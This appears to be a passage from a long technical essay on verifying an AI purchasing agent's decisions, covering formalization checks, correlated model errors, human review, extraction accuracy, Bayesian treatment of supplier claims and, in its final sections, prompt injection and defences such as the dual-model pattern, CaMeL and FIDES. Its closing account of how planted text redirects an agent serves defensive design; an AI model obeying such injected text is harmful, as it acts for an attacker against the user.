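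The advantage also depends on the judge. With weak judges, claimcheck scored up to 27 points higher than a single model without hints. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, it scored within a point of the single model with hints in every language. That comparison used a version of claimcheck whose judge also receives the formal statement. With the main judge, this version scored slightly worse than the version that withholds the statement, so a small advantage may remain.

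The planted errors are often easier to catch than a translator's own mistakes. In Isabelle, 92% of the unfaithful statements simply assert the opposite of the requirement. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier test on model-written Lean statements, in which back-translation did clearly worse than direct comparison.

Variable names can cause this check to miss an error. If a formula compares `completion_day` with `deadline_day`, the description will probably read "the supplier finished by the deadline". This description matches "on time" even if `deadline_day` holds the original deadline and the company has extended it. The describing model needs each variable's informal designation as well as its name.

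### A round trip that a solver can check

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) replaces the judge with a solver. A language model translates a rule into a formula, the formula into English, and that English into a second formula. The solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. On 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, the initial pass rate was between 44.7% and 67.1%, depending on the model and the set of rules. With up to three rounds of repair, the best combination of models reached 90.7% on the traffic rules and 94.7% on the wildlife rules.

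The solver determines exactly whether the two formulas agree, but it doesn't compare either one with the law. If the original translation drops a condition, the English version and the new formula will lack it too, so the two formulas will agree. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions can pass, and call agreement necessary but not sufficient.

Passing may not even be necessary for a translation to be faithful, because an error later in the round trip can make a faithful formula fail. One of the researchers, without knowing the solver's verdicts, compared 25 formulas with the original rules. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had one detail wrong. Passing is therefore some evidence of a good translation, perhaps because rules that are hard to translate cause trouble at every step. *Faithful Autoformalization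 of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which checks back-translations clause by clause, also warns that round trips are not always a reliable test of the original translation.

### Translating the same text several times

Several models can instead translate the original text separately, so that one model's omission doesn't automatically pass to the others. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a commercial service that does this, Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's written policy.

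The service begins by translating the policy into SMT-LIB rules, which people can review. It then handles each answer in four steps:

1. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and conclusions.
2. For each claim that "these premises imply this conclusion", a solver counts how many of the three translations support it.
3. If fewer than all three do, the service by default reports the translation as ambiguous.
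4. Otherwise, the solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy rules. If it does, the service approves the claim as valid.

The paper reports soundness above 99%. In logic, a sound method never proves anything false, but An and colleagues define the word differently:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions).

The test used 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, of which 377 were valid. The researchers made most of the rest by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition. They ran each pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

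| Method | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Soundness | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Two of three must agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| All three must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | None |

The last row is not from the paper, but it follows from the definition. An and colleagues acknowledge that refusing more can raise a system's score on their measure, and they report recall alongside it. When all three translations had to agree, the service failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 valid decisions (85%), and about one approval in 18 was still wrong. Compared with using a single translation, requiring agreement removed 63% of the wrong approvals and 47% of the right ones, so much of the improvement in soundness came from approving less.

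An and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff for a bank or an airline, where a wrong approval does more harm than sending a question to an employee. A language model can also use the solver's feedback to revise a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Revision can add a condition that a chatbot left out, but a purchasing agent can't use it to change a fact, such as the date on which the roofers finished.

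Using three translators guards only against errors in translating the answer. All three work with the same formal version of the policy, which nobody had reviewed in this test, so their agreement can't reveal a mistake in it.

### Agreement as a teaching signal

Redundant translations can also supply training examples. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, have a large model translate each text ten times, and a solver groups equivalent formulas into clusters. They measure disagreement by entropy:

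entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of cluster i. If the clusters' sizes stand in for probabilities, a nine-to-one split has an entropy of about 0.33, and a split of four, three and three has about 1.09. When entropy is low, the method takes a formula from the largest cluster. When it is moderate, a language model chooses between the two largest clusters. When it is high, the method either merges the leading translations or discards the text. The selected formulas then train a smaller model.

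On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, the smaller model's accuracy on one attempt rose from 15.6% to 44.1%. Ordinary training on the large model's translations had already raised it to 39.9%, so selecting translations by agreement added about four points.

In a separate comparison, voting improved accuracy only slightly. When the trained model produced ten translations, one picked at random was right 24.1% of the time, and one picked from the largest cluster was right 25.9% of the time. At least one of the ten was right in only 31.5% of cases, so no method of choosing among them could have exceeded that rate.

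### When translators make the same mistake

Suppose each of three translators misreads 10% of sentences. If their errors are independent, all three misread the same sentence 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the time. But if 3 of those 10 percentage points come from sentences that all three misread in the same way, they will agree on a wrong formula at least 3% of the time. The remaining errors, if independent, add less than 0.04 percentage points. Adding a fourth translator that shares the misreadings can't bring the figure below 3%.

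Adding translators can make an approval less trustworthy, because any one translator's error can spoil a correct agreement, while misreadings they all share still pass. With three translators, all reach the right formula about 77% of the time, and nearly 4% of unanimous decisions are wrong. With ten, all are right only about 46% of the time, and about 6% of unanimous decisions are wrong.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one benchmark, two models would have chosen the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance, but one pair of related models did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and, more worryingly, between more accurate models.

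*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often models make the same mistake, because they offer only a few wrong answers, while a translator can get a formula wrong in many ways. But some sentences are easy to misread in one particular way. If three models all learned mainly from American text, they might all read "04/05" as 5 April. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the Lean translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and they warn that this agreement is not independent confirmation.

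Designers can also create agreement by accident. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had one model write a formal rule from the entry criteria of a clinical trial, and another write a program for a verifier to check against that rule. In an early version, both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, and the program passed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. Maji then had each model read the text separately. Even when the same model did both jobs, only 59.3% of programs passed. The pass rate fell from 78.6% for documents with up to three conditions to 15.4% for those with eight or more.

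Some of this disagreement may come from the instructions, which told one reader to be literal and the other to consider the trial's intent. Maji also had no correct answers to compare with, so the results don't show which reader was wrong. In one case, a program passed because it called the rule it was supposed to match, so designers need to check why the two agree.

### How well people catch errors

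A person might catch a misreading that every model shares. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people judge formal specifications for a simulated game of capture the flag. Each of 62 participants saw up to 30 game positions, each with a specification for one team's plans. For each position, they had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

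Participants judged the specifications correctly 45% of the time. They tended to approve them, so they were usually right about good specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Participants preferred an English version of the specifications, but it didn't measurably improve their accuracy. A company therefore can't assume that a manager will catch a bad rule just because software has translated it into English.

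The game was harder than comparing a rule with a sentence of policy, because participants had to work out everything a specification allowed. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested translation more directly, with people who had studied temporal logic. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, these people made many mistakes when turning English into formulas but tended to do well when turning formulas into English. A trained reviewer could therefore describe the formula in English before reading the policy, as claimcheck's describing model does.

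Experts also disagree. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, three reviewers compared a random sample of Lean translations with the original mathematics, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of cases. In another sample, most reviewers accepted a statement that omitted the condition a ≤ b and was false without it. *ReForm* (2025) reports a high error rate even in formalizations that experts wrote.

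Review works better when people see more than formulas. An and colleagues' service warns reviewers about contradictory rules, uses fixed templates to show the rules in English, and generates test cases with a solver. In a case study, a reviewer spent several hours correcting the formal version of an airline's refund policy. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals then fell from two to none out of 18 invalid answers, and approvals of valid answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. Because there were so few invalid answers, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%, with 95% confidence.

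### Asking about cases instead of formulas

People can help without reading any logic. If two candidate formulas give different verdicts on some case, a solver can find that case, and the author of the rule can say what should happen. For example, three questions to the manager are enough to choose among the six combinations of completion date and deadline that "finished on time" could mean:

| Roofers leave | Notice dated | Inspector signs | Deadline | Would you pay? |
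|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May | 3 May | 4 May | 30 April, extended to 7 May | Yes: the extended deadline counts. No: the original does. |
| 28 April | 3 May | 4 May | 30 April | Yes: the roofers' last day counts. No: one of the other dates does. |
| 28 April | 29 April | 4 May | 30 April | Yes: the notice's date counts. No: the inspector's does. |

The manager can skip the third question after answering yes to the second. Because these questions describe events, they also work when variable names are misleading.

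*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) automates this for temporal logic. Its program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the answers so far. It finds a sequence of events on which its current choice and another formula differ, and asks whether that sequence is acceptable. It then deletes every formula that contradicts the answer. For example, a delivery robot's owner may want each object delivered before the robot picks up another. Rejecting the sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver" rules out formulas that only require a delivery at some later point.

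When it compared all the rivals, the program identified all 36 target formulas, from as many as 5.1 million candidates. It needed an average of 6.2 questions after ten initial examples, or 2.5 when it used only sequences possible in a given environment. However, the teacher was a simulation that had the target formula and labelled every sequence correctly. If a real manager gave one wrong answer, the program would delete the right formula.

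The questions also can't reveal a requirement that every candidate lacks, such as finished gutters. Designers can reduce this risk by also asking about ordinary cases on which every candidate agrees. If the manager answers one with "No, the gutters aren't up", the list of candidates is incomplete.

### The text, the author and the roof

A formula can match a text even when the text doesn't express what its author wanted. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) combines back-translation with several other checks on requirements for medical devices, but says that none of these checks directly measures faithfulness to the original intent.

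For example, the airline's refund policy offers a possible refund if a departure is delayed by at least five hours, but An and colleagues found it unclear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can claim one. Three models could translate the rule the same way, and a back-translation could match the policy closely, even if the airline meant something else. Only someone with authority over the policy can settle what it means. Answering a question about a particular passenger requires knowing the airline's intent, though the airline may not have decided until somebody asks.

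Even when a formal statement matches the author's intent, the agent can have its facts wrong. Suppose the manager's answers establish that "on time" means the roofers left the site by the deadline in force. The company can then use that rule for every roofing invoice, but it has to find out when the roofers left.

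## Extracting facts from documents and web pages

The agent has to extract the day the roofers left and the deadline in force from documents and web pages. Extraction fills the fields of a typed representation, producing short, checkable records. Much of the proponents' case depends on these records.

### How a model fills in a record

Designers begin with a schema, which lists the fields and gives each one a type and a description. Part of a schema for the Hartley job might look like this:

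```
"completion_date": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$",
  "description": "Day the last roofer left the site.
                  Null if the notice does not give it."
}
```

The pattern requires four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens. Software can enforce the type and the pattern but not the description, which is the variable's informal designation, written where the model will read it.

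Many systems then use constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software tracks the current position in the schema and rules out every token that would violate the schema. For example, if the model has written "2026-" in the completion field, only a digit can come next. The record therefore fits the schema unless generation stops early.

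Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding with five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 79% to 100% of outputs fitted the schema, depending on the model; with constraints, all did. Constraints also removed some content errors, such as a price written as "$4.98" in a numeric field. But one model, asked to search the web and send an email, requested only the search, with or without constraints. The schema did not prevent this because it accepted a single action as a complete answer. Another model requested both actions, but its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." For models whose tool calls were already well formed, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing a schema changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points.

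Designers can add two checks once the record is complete. An ordinary program can apply validation rules, such as "the completion date is not before the start of work". The system can also attach a source pointer to each value: a quotation, a page number, or a box around the words the value came from.

### What types catch on the invoice

Suppose the company and Hartley signed the contract on 2 March, and the roofers finished on 4 May. The agent could fill the completion field wrongly in at least four ways:

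| Recorded value | What went wrong | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| completed | The model copied a word | The pattern |
| 2026-02-31 | The date doesn't exist | A calendar check |
| 2026-03-02 | The model took the signing date | Only a comparison with other facts |
| 2026-04-05 | The model swapped day and month | Only a comparison with other facts |

The impossible date resembles an example in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026), where an invoice dated 12 February 2024 yields "2024-02-31". This date passes a check of the digit pattern but fails a calendar check. The calendar check detects a swapped day and month only if the swap produces a month above 12. In a non-leap year, swapping day and month turns 132 of the 365 dates (36%) into a different valid date.

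A schema can also hide a model's uncertainty. A model that writes freely can answer "4 May or 5 April", but a date field holds only one date. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) measured something close to this in *LLMStructBench*. They had GPT-4o turn 995 records into workplace emails about matters such as sick leave and equipment loans, checked the emails by hand, and asked 22 open models to recover the records. Every prompt included the schema, and in one set-up software also enforced it during decoding.

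| Total across models | Schema in the prompt only | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Perfect records | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Enforcement almost eliminated unusable outputs and more than halved the missing values, but it produced 46% more wrong values and extra fields, and slightly fewer perfect records. For a verified agent this is worse overall, because a missing completion date blocks the payment, whereas a wrong one goes to the verifier as a fact. Designers can limit the damage by letting the field be empty, as the Hartley schema does, or by letting it hold a list, so that the model can return both 4 May and 5 April.

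The two best models, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, each had an F1 score of 0.96 but got only about 52% of the emails entirely right. (F1 combines precision, the share of returned values that are right, with recall, the share of required values that the system found.) The 52% understates their accuracy, because a record counted as imperfect if the model paraphrased a free-text field, such as the description of a computer fault. Both models are also old. But the gap between accuracy on fields and accuracy on whole records is general. Goh and Mueller had GPT-5 fill in 56 fields of personal information per document, and it got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46% of the documents entirely right. If errors were independent, only about 30% of the documents would have been perfect, so errors tend to cluster in difficult documents.

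### Large schemas and long documents

Two companies published benchmarks called ExtractBench in 2026, and their main results concern different failures. Contextual AI published the first in February (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026, *ExtractBench*). It tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 PDFs with five schemas. People had spent 68 hours preparing the correct answers. None of the models produced a valid record for any of the seven company financial reports, whose schema had 369 fields.

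Most of these failures concerned format. In 20 of the 42 attempts the model left a stray comma before a closing bracket, which a simple program could delete, and in 19 it returned nothing. The share of valid records across the whole benchmark fell from 51% to 37% when Ferguson and colleagues switched on each provider's own version of constrained decoding, which should have helped. The providers' software rejected some schemas as too complex, including one for résumés that had worked reasonably well without constrained decoding.

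An invalid record is a nuisance but not a danger, because the verifier receives nothing to approve. The results for loan agreements are more worrying for a company that pays invoices. The loan schema had only 13 fields, and the documents averaged 137 pages. The Claude models scored zero because their provider's service refused PDFs of more than 100 pages. The OpenAI and Google models filled 81% to 87% of the fields correctly. Most of their remaining fields were wrong in otherwise valid records, and a verifier would have accepted those records.

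*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), the later benchmark, came out in July and tested 14 systems on 370 documents of 67 types. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had to produce each record in a single pass, fell from 87.9% on short documents to 27.9% on long ones. The steadiest system was LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, a commercial extraction service. Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells it.

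| System | Up to 10 pages | More than 50 pages | Receipts and invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9% | 27.9% | 97.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 78.9% | 98.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1% | 88.1% | 99.2% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6% | 94.4% | 97.4% |

The scores are average F1. Gemini's errors on long documents were mainly omissions, with 83.7% precision but only 26.5% recall. It typically read the start of a long list correctly and then stopped. Only 20 documents had more than 50 pages, so the figures in that column are rough.

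Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, which can search a document, write a program to parse it, and check the result before answering. Accuracy depends on the agent as well as the model. GPT-5.5 scored 88.7% across all the documents when it answered in one pass, and 93.6% inside Codex. With schemas of more than 150 fields, Codex returned a record for all 35 documents and scored 90.3%, so the complete failure in February no longer applies to the best systems. Both benchmarks predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

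LlamaIndex had an obvious interest in the outcome, although its product was not the best on receipts and invoices. For many of the real documents, Zhang and colleagues built the answer key by running several extraction systems and accepting a value if all of them agreed on it. If every system misread "04/05" as 5 April, the key would contain the same mistake. They avoided this problem with the scanned forms, which people checked field by field, and with the artificial long lists, whose values they knew in advance.

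### Web pages that change

Companies that read many similar web pages often have a language model write a scraper, a small program that finds the same field on each page. This is cheaper than having the model read every page. *LiveWeb-IE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested such scrapers on 15 live websites with 342 requests for text, images and links. The model wrote each scraper from the first page of a group of similar pages, and the scraper then ran on the others. The best system, built on GPT-4o, had an F1 of 48.6%, while six human experts scored 86.6%.

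The result is weak evidence of how well a current model would read a single completion notice, since the models are old and a scraper has to work on pages that the model never saw. But it does show a risk that PDFs don't have. The F1 of model-written scrapers was on average more than 15% lower on websites whose layout had changed since an earlier snapshot. A scraper that takes the second date on Hartley's page may be right all spring, then start returning the date of the quotation, which is also a valid date, when Hartley redesigns the site.

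### Clinical records and human error

Hospitals have studied extraction closely because a wrong value in a patient's record can do harm. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* used a model to fill in radiation-oncology forms from doctors' notes, at about 16 seconds per note. The results matched the hospital's routine records in 83.8% of test cases, and the model disagreed with a specific value in 8.6%. Reviewers found that about 7.5% of the routine data was wrong, so some of the disagreements may have been the hospital's mistakes, and the model's true error rate could be lower than 8.6%.

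Accuracy also depends on the type of information being extracted. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026) tested three older models on 36 medical studies. The models extracted background facts without error 82% to 92% of the time, but ChatGPT-4o did so for the studies' outcomes only 64% of the time. A completion date is more like a background fact, while a judgement about whether the work met the contract is more like an outcome.

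These studies suggest that people are less accurate than the phrase "human review" implies. If a clerk's entries were wrong as often as the hospital's routine data, replacing the clerk with an agent that misreads one field in a hundred would give a company far more accurate records. That would be a good reason to use the agent, but it would not prove that the agent's payments are safe.

### Five kinds of error

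Ferguson and colleagues distinguish omission, where a system leaves out a value in the document, from hallucination, where it supplies a value that isn't there. A verified agent needs a finer classification because different checks catch different mistakes.

| Error | Example on the Hartley job | Cross-field rule | Second source | Cited passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The agent drops a line from the invoice | Yes, if the lines should add up to a total | Yes, if it lists the same work | No, since nothing is cited |
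| Invented | The notice gives no completion date, but the record does | Only if the date is impossible | Usually | Yes |
| Misattributed | The signing date is in the completion field | If it is out of order | Usually | Yes, if somebody reads the words around it |
| Wrongly normalized | "04/05" becomes 5 April | If it is out of order | Yes, if it writes the date another way | Only if the reader notices the ambiguity |
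| Outdated | The agent uses a price that an amendment has replaced | Rarely | Yes, if it is the current record | Only if the citation shows the version |

Goh and Mueller give real examples of invention and misattribution from the small model GPT-4.1-mini. It invented an insured object, "OBJ-000001", for a claim about a customer who slipped in a shop. It also put "sex" in the field for a person's sex, taking the word from a message about a "sex education seminar". They also report that several models confused similar items in one document, such as dates, an error that can put a signing date in the completion field.

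Scanned documents also lead to misread characters. On a degraded scan of a bankruptcy list, Codex dropped the spaces between words and garbled the email addresses. A company can avoid this by asking suppliers for digital files.

**Cross-field rules** are easy to run and apply the same check every time, but whether they catch an error depends on what the other fields happen to contain. If the roofers started work on 13 April, the rule that completion can't come before the start rejects both the signing date of 2 March and the swapped date of 5 April. If they started on 30 March, the swapped date passes. Rules can also reveal mistakes in the document itself. Goh and Mueller describe a lease with a term of "five years" that runs from 1 January 2009 to 31 December 2014, which is six years. An official certificate gives the end as 31 December 2013. A published answer key recorded 2014, which a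 rule that adds the term to the starting date would have flagged.

**A second source** works best when it differs from the first in origin and format. If the mail server stamped Hartley's notice on 4 May, a completion date of 5 April looks suspicious, because suppliers seldom wait a month to report that they have finished. A second model that reads the same notice is a weaker check. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (2026) reports that requiring two older models to agree cut the rate of invented values from about 2.5% to 0.25%, but when the models agreed, they were still wrong about 6% of the time. Two models can easily pick the same wrong date from a page, even though they seldom invent the same value.

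A second source matters most for catching outdated values. Suppose an amendment lowers the contract price from £12,000 to £11,000, but the agent reads the original contract. It will approve an invoice for £11,400, and the error will be hard to spot because every field has the right type and the citation leads to a genuine clause. The remedy is to check which version is in force, for example in the company's register of contracts. Yang, Kim and colleagues deliberately asked only for facts that were unlikely to change, so their scores don't measure this kind of error.

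### Source pointers as a check

A program can confirm that a quotation occurs in a document, which exposes many invented values with very little computation, but it can't confirm that the quotation supports the value. For example, a model might give 2 March as a contract's completion date and quote "Signed on 2 March". The quotation is in the contract, but only a reader who understands it will see that it gives the date of signing. Except when a value is purely invented, a pointer to the source text therefore helps with review but can't replace it.

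Links to the source do seem to help reviewers. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, four clinicians each extracted data from ten patients' charts by hand, and for ten more patients corrected values extracted by a model, each linked to its source. The gains in speed and accuracy named in the title come from only four people, but they make sense because judging a highlighted sentence is quicker than searching a chart for it. However, a reviewer who looks only at the highlighted sentence may miss a correction three pages later.

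Current systems are also poor at producing exact pointers. Zhang and colleagues counted a pointer as correct only if the value was right and the box around its source overlapped the true location well enough. The best system, again LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, scored 46.4%. When it had to name only the right page, it scored 84.9%. A page number is enough for a one-page completion notice, but if a contract page has four dates, the reviewer still has to find the right one. General models and coding agents scored zero because they don't return such pointers by default.

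If an employee has to open every pointer, the company loses much of the benefit of automation. Goh and Mueller propose using a second model to score how trustworthy each field is, so that people check only the doubtful ones. They describe companies whose staff handle 1% to 5% of cases and leave the rest to the software. Their employer, Cleanlab, develops the scoring method. In their tests it found errors better than the rival methods did, but a mistake that both models make could still get a high score.

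### How far the rates are from a proof

The best score on receipts and invoices is 99.2%, or roughly one wrong value in 125. The scoring is strict, so some of these errors are only formatting differences. If the same rate held for the Hartley record, up to 4% of invoices would have at least one wrong value among the five. Matching the proof would require an error rate of about two in ten million per field, which is 40,000 times lower.

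Checks can narrow that gap. Suppose cross-field rules, a second source and a reviewed citation each catch 90% of the errors that reach them. One error in a thousand would then survive all three, leaving eight wrong values per million, still 40 times too many. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the three checks as independent. For example, a date with its day and month swapped passes the cross-field rule if it falls between the start of work and the deadline, and a reviewer who writes dates in the American style will approve it too.

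These benchmarks also couldn't reveal an error rate that low if a system achieved it, because a test can't measure errors much rarer than the mistakes in its own answer key. Goh and Mueller found substantial errors in every public benchmark of this kind that they reviewed, including an examination date labelled as a date of birth. The hospital's routine records were wrong far more often than the best extraction systems are on invoices. A test that could measure such a low rate would need millions of documents, and people would have to produce almost perfect answers for all of them.

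Better models will probably make extraction several times more accurate, as they have already done for many formalization tasks. A 40,000-fold improvement is much harder, and the surest way to achieve it is to collect the facts in a structured form instead of extracting them from text. If Hartley's clerk enters the completion date in a form with separate boxes for day, month and year, a simple program can copy it. The recorded date will then be exactly what the clerk entered, though the roofers may not have finished by that date.

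## What a page says and whether it is true

Suppose Hartley's clerk enters 28 April in the form, and the agent copies the date without error. The deadline is 30 April, so the verifier approves the payment. But on 30 April half the roof still has no tiles. The agent made the mistake of treating a supplier's claim as a fact.

A world model can avoid this by having two variables where the purchasing agent has one. *Stated completion date* is the date on Hartley's notice, which the agent observes. *On time* is true if the roofers finished by the deadline, which the agent has to infer. Having two variables lets designers estimate how reliable the source is, instead of listing "the notice gives the true date" as an assumption beside the proof.

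### A notice as evidence

Reliability takes two numbers. A firm that posts an on-time notice for every job never fails to announce a punctual one, but its notices carry no information. The company therefore needs to know how often Hartley posts an on-time notice when the job is on time, and how often when it is late. Suppose the figures are 95% and 5%, and that Hartley finishes 80% of its jobs on time. By Bayes' rule,

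P(on time | notice) = (0.95 × 0.8) ÷ (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.76 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 98.7%.

The remaining 1.3% is more than twice the assumed 0.5% chance of misreading a field, so for this variable the company would gain more by finding a better source than by improving the reader.

The payment rule can use the probability directly, for example by requiring at least a 99% chance that the job was on time. Hartley's notice alone would then not release the money, because it raises the odds from 4:1 to 76:1, or about 98.7%. Suppose an inspector who hasn't seen the notice confirms 90% of on-time jobs and 1% of late ones. The inspector's confirmation would multiply the odds by 90, to 6,840:1. If the inspector only copies Hartley's date, the odds stay at 76:1.

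The 5% may also be an average over two kinds of firm. Suppose 96% of roofing firms post a false notice for one late job in a hundred, while the other 4% do so for every late job. If the company finds that Hartley posted one false notice on another job, the chance that Hartley belongs to the second group rises from 4% to 81%, and its next notice provides very little evidence.

| What the company has | Chance of this evidence if on time | Chance if late | Probability that the job was on time |
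|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence about this job | – | – | 80% |
| Hartley's notice | 95% | 5% | 98.7% |
| The notice and an independent inspection | 85.5% | 0.05% | 99.985% |
| The notice, after one earlier false notice | 95% | 81% | 82.5% |

A world model that gives every notice its own fixed 5% would miss the drop in the last row. It needs one variable for the supplier's honesty, shared by all the supplier's notices.

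A verifier can check this arithmetic but not the figures that go into it. If the designers know only that the rate of false notices lies between 1% and 10%, the world model can include the whole range, and the verifier has to use the worst case, 97.4%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the company would have to check 59 late jobs and find no false notices. With one job in five running late, that means visiting about 300 roofs, each on the day of its deadline. For the notice alone to match the proved bound of one in a million, Hartley would have to post false notices for fewer than four in every million late jobs. Past visits are also a poor guide to how a supplier will behave if it has since learned that a notice is enough to get paid.

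### How Scientist AI treats text

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build the distinction between claims and facts into how an AI system learns. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains its observations with causal models. These models connect observed statements to latent ones, whose truth the system has to infer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the research organisation LawZero and several universities, sets out how such a system would handle text.

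Before training, software would turn most sources into records of who claimed what, where and when. "Hartley wrote that the roof was finished on 28 April" is true even if the roof was not finished that day, so a system can learn from it without learning a falsehood. The statement "The roof was finished on 28 April" could enter the data only if it came from a direct measurement, a computation or a proof. Otherwise, the system would treat it as a hypothesis.

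Whenever the data contains a claim, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. The clerk might instead have wanted the money or misheard the foreman. One fact can explain many claims. If Hartley, the inspector and a neighbour all report a finished roof, the simplest explanation is usually that the roof is finished. The system must apply the same reasoning as in the inspector's case to a vast number of statements.

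A user could then ask such a system whether the roof is finished, not just what a roofing firm would probably write about it. Models trained to continue human text mainly learn to answer the second kind of question.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) explains more fully where a claim comes from. An author's beliefs and desires produce an intention, which produces the words. A notice can become false at any of these points. The clerk may believe a foreman who is wrong, lie to get paid early, or type 28 April instead of 8 May by mistake. An independent inspection can expose all three, while a phone call to an honest clerk will probably correct only the typing error.

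The LawZero paper presents a design with conditional proofs, and nobody could install that design in a purchasing agent today. The paper specifies what the software that labels claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. It assumes that facts will tend to explain the data better than imitation does, a premise that still needs testing. Its accuracy results hold in the limit as data and computing power grow without bound.

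Its safety guarantee is relative to the best inference from the available data. If the only evidence about the roof is Hartley's notice, a perfect system of this kind would still report 98.7% and be wrong about one such notice in 77. Bengio and colleagues also require that nobody has selected the training data to mislead, and their guarantees don't cover adversarial queries or prompt injection.

### Text written to redirect an agent

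Prompt injection is text that somebody places in a document or web page to make a language model follow their instructions instead of the user's. It works because the model receives the manager's request and the supplier's page as one sequence of words, and has only its training to distinguish which part to obey. An injection differs from a false completion date, which misleads an agent that is still trying to do what the manager asked.

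Developers can train models to resist such text or add a detector that filters it out. But *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers who adapt to these defences still get past them. Several groups have therefore designed agents to stay safe even if an attacker completely controls the model that reads the page.

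The software developer Simon Willison proposed the basic design, the dual-model pattern, in 2023. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes how it works. A *privileged* model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its answer goes into a named variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. Ordinary software fills in the value when the tool runs.

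CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, extends this pattern. The privileged model writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the Hartley invoice, it might look like this, with `ask_reader` standing for a call to the quarantined model:

```
completed = ask_reader(notice, "completion date")
amount = ask_reader(invoice, "amount")
if completed <= deadline and amount <= contract_price:
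    pay(hartley_account, amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks those records against a policy before each tool call. For example, a policy could require account numbers to come from the company's own register. The notice can only change the value of a variable, not add a line to the program.

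### Labels and restricted types

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies an older security technique called information-flow control. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from a mixture of the two is untrusted. Under the strictest policy, a consequential action can go ahead only if the decision to take it and all its inputs are trusted. That policy would block the Hartley payment, because the date and the amount come from a web page.

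FIDES can relax the policy by also labelling data with its type. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, so a yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a fixed list, and both rank below free text. A policy may let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence an action, because the answer carries only one bit of information.

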